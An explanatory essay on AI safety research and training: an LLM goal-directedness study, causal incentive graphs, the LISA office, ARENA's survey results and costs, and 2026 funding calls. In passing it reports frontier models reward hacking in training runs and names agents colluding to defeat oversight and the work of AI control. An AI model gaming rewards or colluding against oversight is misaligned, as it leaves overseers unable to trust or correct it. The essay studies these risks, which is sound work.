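To estimate the denominator, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on parts of a task, then simulated how well each model would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it had in the tests. The tasks involved stacking three to five blocks. In one, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower using noisy measurements that it could repeat without limit.

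Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model, at least for tasks involving blocks.

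The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the team gave up on testing reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents. They also measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to be brief, it may stop after one measurement because it is pursuing brevity. This matters for safety because a model with a low score could still be strongly pursuing some other goal.

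Looking inside the model is one way round the problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which try to read goal-related information from a model's internal activity before and after it reasons. In the behavioural tests, the agent coped with changes to the environment that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour, which tests without such cues would have missed.

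### From a possible incentive to actual behaviour

The obvious objection to reading incentives off a graph is that a path shows only what could be valuable for some choice of numbers. In PyCID's simplest example, an arrow leads from the applicant's strength to accuracy, so by the graphical test, controlling the applicant's strength could be valuable. With the numbers given, however, control has no value because the program already predicts perfectly.

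Even when an incentive is real, it describes how an optimal agent would behave, and training may not produce one. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues list computational limits and the choice of learning algorithm among the other influences on behaviour. The block-stacking models failed to make gains that were well within their abilities. However, the forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic saw reward hacking in recent training runs, so some trained systems do exploit flawed rewards. This supports taking such incentives seriously, but it doesn't test the graphs, because nobody used them to predict which exploits would appear.

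The graphs can also miss incentives. In a common training design, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them by predicting the reward. The actor's payoff is the critic's score, which does not depend on the state the action leads to, so the single-agent test finds no incentive to control that state. But the critic learns to score actions by the rewards they bring, so the actor ends up behaving as if it wanted to control the state. The test misses this because it treats the critic as fixed, even though the critic adapts.

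The tests are strongest when they find no path. If the graph is correct and a single agent makes a single decision, no choice of payoffs or probabilities can create the incentive, so a designer can rule it out without knowing those numbers. But an agent may still show a behaviour it gains nothing from. When two grades are equally good guesses, the grade predictor that sees only gender could predict one for men and the other for women without losing accuracy.

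## Building the field: the case Fox made and the results reported

Fox, Brozowski and colleagues made their public case for LISA in February 2024. They called AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it had no agreed framework for its problems or methods. They argued that the most useful research agenda might not exist yet, so people should try many. Their case did not rest on causal models or any other single approach. Universities had traditionally done research for the public good, but the founders thought AI was advancing too fast, and in too unfamiliar a way, for universities to manage alone.

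They also argued that MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, and some doctoral programmes were producing strong researchers who then struggled to find safety jobs. Those who continued their research alone were less productive and had nobody to challenge their ideas. Those who wanted to start an organisation had to find co-founders without a network and set up a legal entity before they could receive grants.

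London seemed a good place to fix this. According to the founders, it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. Many local researchers and engineers wanted to work on safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit, set up an AI Safety Institute and eased immigration for researchers.

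### How an office was supposed to help

The plan matched a service to each obstacle. A shared office would give lone researchers colleagues to criticise their ideas over lunch or help with coding problems. Annual fellowships would support people who had already done promising work. Each fellow would meet Fox, the Research Director, every two weeks for criticism and mentoring, and report on progress every three months. LISA would help with visas and act as a fiscal sponsor, receiving grants for projects that have no legal entity of their own. It would also host training programmes such as MATS and ARENA, so that newcomers worked alongside established researchers. Long-term residents would pay according to their circumstances.

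The founders drew this plan as a causal graph. Like the graphs in Fox's research, it shows what might affect what, but not how strongly. The strength matters because the founders themselves blamed a shortage of jobs. Office space and good colleagues may make researchers more productive but don't provide an income, whereas the fellowships would pay a salary for as long as they were funded.

Fox and colleagues also answered three objections, one of which was that the people LISA supported might achieve little. The founders planned to back many different agendas, so that not all would fail for the same reason, and to have experts vet applicants. LISA intended to admit mainly researchers with a good record or a convincing reference, and its advisory board came from organisations already in the building. This is a sensible way to avoid weak research, but it favours agendas that established people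 already recognise, which makes it harder to back many different ones.

Another objection was that the best researchers would leave for industry. The founders replied that a safety job in industry was also a success for LISA, and that companies neglected many research agendas. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard for the plan to fail, since researchers count in its favour whether they stay or leave. Researchers who would have done the same work without LISA would count against it.

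The founders argued that the AI Safety Institute did not make LISA redundant, because the Institute evaluated the most advanced models while LISA would house fundamental research. Apollo Research, one of LISA's tenants, was already a partner of the Institute.

### LISA by 2026

LISA's office soon filled up, and by autumn 2024 it held about 80 to 100 people, according to ARENA. LISA registered as a charity in January 2025, according to *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* on OpenCharities. In a later strategy summary, LISA lists Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact among its tenants, along with five programmes that train researchers.

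Fox and Mike Brozowski, the Operations Director, had led the centre before LISA advertised for its first chief executive in early 2025. The job paid £95,000 to £125,000 a year and called for experience as a senior manager, founder or executive. Applicants had to be interested in AI safety, but previous experience of the field was only "desirable". In March the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended £1,268,000 in general support, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees, including Ryan Kidd, a member of LISA's original team, and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI.

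ARENA's participants in summer 2026 rated the value of being at LISA at 9.4 out of 10, but several said that noise and crowding made it hard to concentrate. There is clearly demand for the space, but it is harder to say whether it improved anyone's research. As early evidence of success, the founders mostly cited who had moved in and who had hired residents, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Safety Institute.

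### What ARENA teaches and measures

Much more data exists on ARENA. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks cover:

- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it;
- evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies.

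Participants spend most of this time on coding exercises, usually in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand. In the last week they do a small project of their own. The evaluations week was new in the fourth round, when Fox was director and the number of participants rose from 11 to 33.

ARENA judges each round by whether it found strong participants, taught them machine-learning skills, brought them into the AI safety community and sped up their careers. The evidence comes mainly from surveys at the start and end of the course. In the fourth round, participants rated their skills only at the end, giving themselves between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7 on specific tasks in the three main subjects. From the fifth round on, ARENA asked for ratings out of 10 both before and after the course.

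Some participants in the sixth round told ARENA that they had only later realised how weak their skills had been at the start, which would make the true gains larger than the reported ones. ARENA then asked participants in the seventh round how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right.

| Round | Applications | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Estimated weeks to learn it all alone | Safety jobs confirmed by the last day |
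|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | about 350 | 33 | end only | end only | end only | 10.2 | 4 |
| 5.0, spring 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 9.3 | 8 |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 10.8 | 4 |
| 7.0, winter 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 9.4 | none reported |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 571 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 9.6 | 6 |

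The gains are large and consistent, and participants also reported gains on specific tasks. In the eighth round, for example, their average confidence in building a standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. But these ratings measure confidence rather than performance. ARENA gives applicants a coding test before admitting them, and giving a similar test at the end would be more informative than another self-rating.

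A higher rating also doesn't show how much the course contributed. Evaluations had the largest gain in every round with before-and-after ratings. Yet participants in those rounds thought they could have learned that week's material alone in 1.3 to 1.6 weeks, so the course saved them little time. Their estimates for interpretability and reinforcement learning were 2.4 to 3.5 weeks. But self-study may be the wrong comparison for some people. One participant in the eighth round wrote that ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

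### Jobs and the dispute over cost

The job figures need even more care, because most of the eight participants in the fifth round who had job offers already held them when the course began, as did all six in the eighth. ARENA attributes three hiring processes to the course or its location at LISA, one in the seventh round and two in the eighth. It calls the latter two "counterfactual placements", although a hiring process may not lead to a job. The surveys also end on the last day of the course, before most participants have had time to find work.

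A reader commented on the report on the fourth round that nobody could judge ARENA's cost-effectiveness without knowing what it cost. The reader also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to find out that AI safety didn't suit you, compared with joining a hackathon.

Fox replied in December 2024 that ARENA was "among the most cost-effective technical AI safety training programmes". He argued that it was highly selective, and that each extra participant cost relatively little because ARENA paid for travel and accommodation but not a stipend. Four of the 33 participants had moved straight into safety jobs, and 24 more were pursuing them. He added that hackathons introduced people to the field, whereas ARENA participants trained for weeks and produced a project.

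The reply didn't include a figure for the cost. Another reader pointed to a £245,895 grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024), and asked whether it had paid for this round. If the grant was the round's only funding, the cost was about £7,500 per participant, or about £61,000 for each of the four jobs if ARENA was responsible for all of them, and more if it was responsible for fewer.

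The next grant was £817,200, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). ARENA's report on the seventh round refers to a "2025 grant period". If the grant covered rounds five to seven and was all spent on them, the cost was about £9,700 for each of 84 participants. These estimates leave out LISA's own funding and the pay that participants gave up.

Fox's point about selectivity can also count against ARENA, because the more promising the participants are, the more of them would probably have found safety jobs without it. Two participants became less sure that AI safety was right for them. The report had described such changes of mind as a benefit, since they showed that people could test their fit for the field, while Fox defended the number as low attrition. If both interpretations are accepted, either a high or a low number would count in ARENA's favor.

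### Would they have become researchers anyway?

A survey of people whom ARENA selected and who finished the course can help organisers run it, for example by showing which lectures are too fast or that summer accommodation needs air conditioning. It can also show that participants feel better prepared, but not how many would have done just as well without ARENA, because that requires a comparison with similar people who did not attend.

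Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a good comparison group. James Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, has mentioned an unpublished analysis which found that attending made a difference for borderline applicants. He acknowledged that the prestige of a place, rather than the teaching, might explain the difference.

Hindmarch was replying to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a research manager at MATS who had attended ARENA and taught on it. The manager thought that ARENA's main benefit to the field was as a signal of quality to other programmes. Many participants had already done safety research before arriving. At least four people from ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, had gone on to leading research fellowships, but the manager suspected that they would have had a good chance anyway. Hindmarch answered that their success might equally show that a structured course makes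 people better applicants. Four successes can't settle this without a comparison group, which ARENA's own surveys also lack.

Evidence from other programmes has similar limits. *Where do MATS alumni go?* uses a survey of 123 former MATS fellows from the third quarter of 2025, so it can follow careers for much longer than ARENA's surveys do. But the alumni chose whether to respond, and successful ones were overrepresented. It also cautions that alumni's opinions about what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week, part-time course for people who cannot leave their jobs or families. TARA calls the model cost-effective, but in a post that also seeks funding for another cohort. ARENA has alumni at Apollo Research, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. None of this evidence separates the effect of training from the effect of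 choosing people who were likely to succeed.

### When AI writes the code

The research manager at MATS also objected to what ARENA teaches. Its exercises are small and self-contained, with tests that show whether an answer is right. Research in AI safety now involves writing code with language models, designing experiments and deciding what is worth trying. The manager proposed making ARENA's existing exercises a condition of entry and spending the four main weeks on short research projects. Hindmarch expected this to work well for people who met the condition, but he thought few would, because people struggle to get through the material alone. He also noted that many programmes already offered research experience, while fewer taught technical skills.

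Coding agents have strengthened the case for change. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) reported that an agent given a few papers and a generic outline of the research process could produce a plausible submission to an academic workshop after a few hours of computing. If an agent can do that, the ability to turn a published method into working code, which several ARENA participants named as their most valuable gain, is no longer scarce. Choosing a good question and noticing when a plausible result is wrong become more important. Both still require some technical understanding, so the argument is stronger against ARENA's emphasis on implementation than against technical training in general.

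ARENA has moved partly in this direction. For the eighth round it added exercises on investigating misaligned models and on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is untrustworthy. Working with coding agents was among the topics participants most often asked it to add. Participants' estimate of how long it would take to learn interpretability on their own fell from 3.5 weeks in the sixth round to 2.4 in the eighth. AI tutors might explain the drop, but the estimate for reinforcement learning was 3.3 weeks in both rounds.

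### Two funding calls in 2026

Fox's defence of ARENA's cost is his own statement, although he was also speaking for the programme. The two calls for proposals he posted in 2026, however, set out the priorities of Schmidt Sciences and its partners, and Fox may not agree with everything in them.

Schmidt Sciences is offering grants of one to three years through its Science of Trustworthy AI program, some of up to $1 million and others of $1 million to $5 million or more. It is most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grants. LISA's founders had planned to spread support across many individuals and small groups. Both believe the field lacks a mature science, but Schmidt Sciences is more willing to concentrate its money.

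The accompanying research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, has three aims:

- **Explain and forecast misalignment.** Researchers should find out why models that behave well in training pursue unintended goals when conditions change, and look for early signs of such failures.
- **Improve measurement and intervention.** A good evaluation should measure the property it claims to measure, predict behaviour in real use and remain informative when developers or models try to do well on it. Interventions should change what a model learns, not just what it says.
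- **Oversee systems that outperform people, and address risks from interacting agents.** One problem is how a weaker supervisor can check a stronger model, for instance by having models debate each other. Another is how to detect agents that collude to defeat oversight.

Parts of the agenda are close to Fox's research. One of its questions is when "goal" is the right concept for predicting a model's behaviour, which is also the question behind the measure of goal-directedness he helped develop. Another is how evaluations can work when developers, evaluators and models have different information, which is a problem in game theory. However, Schmidt Sciences credits experts from universities, industry and non-profits with informing the agenda, so the overlap is weak evidence of Fox's personal influence.

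The joint call, worth up to $10 million, concerns agents that belong to different people or companies and interact on shared digital infrastructure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that making each model safe is not enough, because groups of agents can collude, come into conflict or destabilise one another. Google DeepMind lists four priorities: realistic test environments; the science of how networks of agents behave; secure systems for identity, reputation and commitment; and methods for monitoring and controlling large populations of agents.

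Grants last one or two years and are either up to $300,000 or from $300,000 to $1 million. Companies may take part but cannot lead a project. Independent researchers may apply, but they need a fiscal sponsor or a non-profit host to receive money. This is one of the obstacles LISA's founders described in 2024.

One selection criterion is "philanthropic fit", meaning whether there is a clear reason why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Reviewers therefore have to consider what would happen without the grant before they award it, although their answer will still be a judgement. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the partners expected to announce awards in the autumn. Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects one year at a time, and later payments depend partly on progress.
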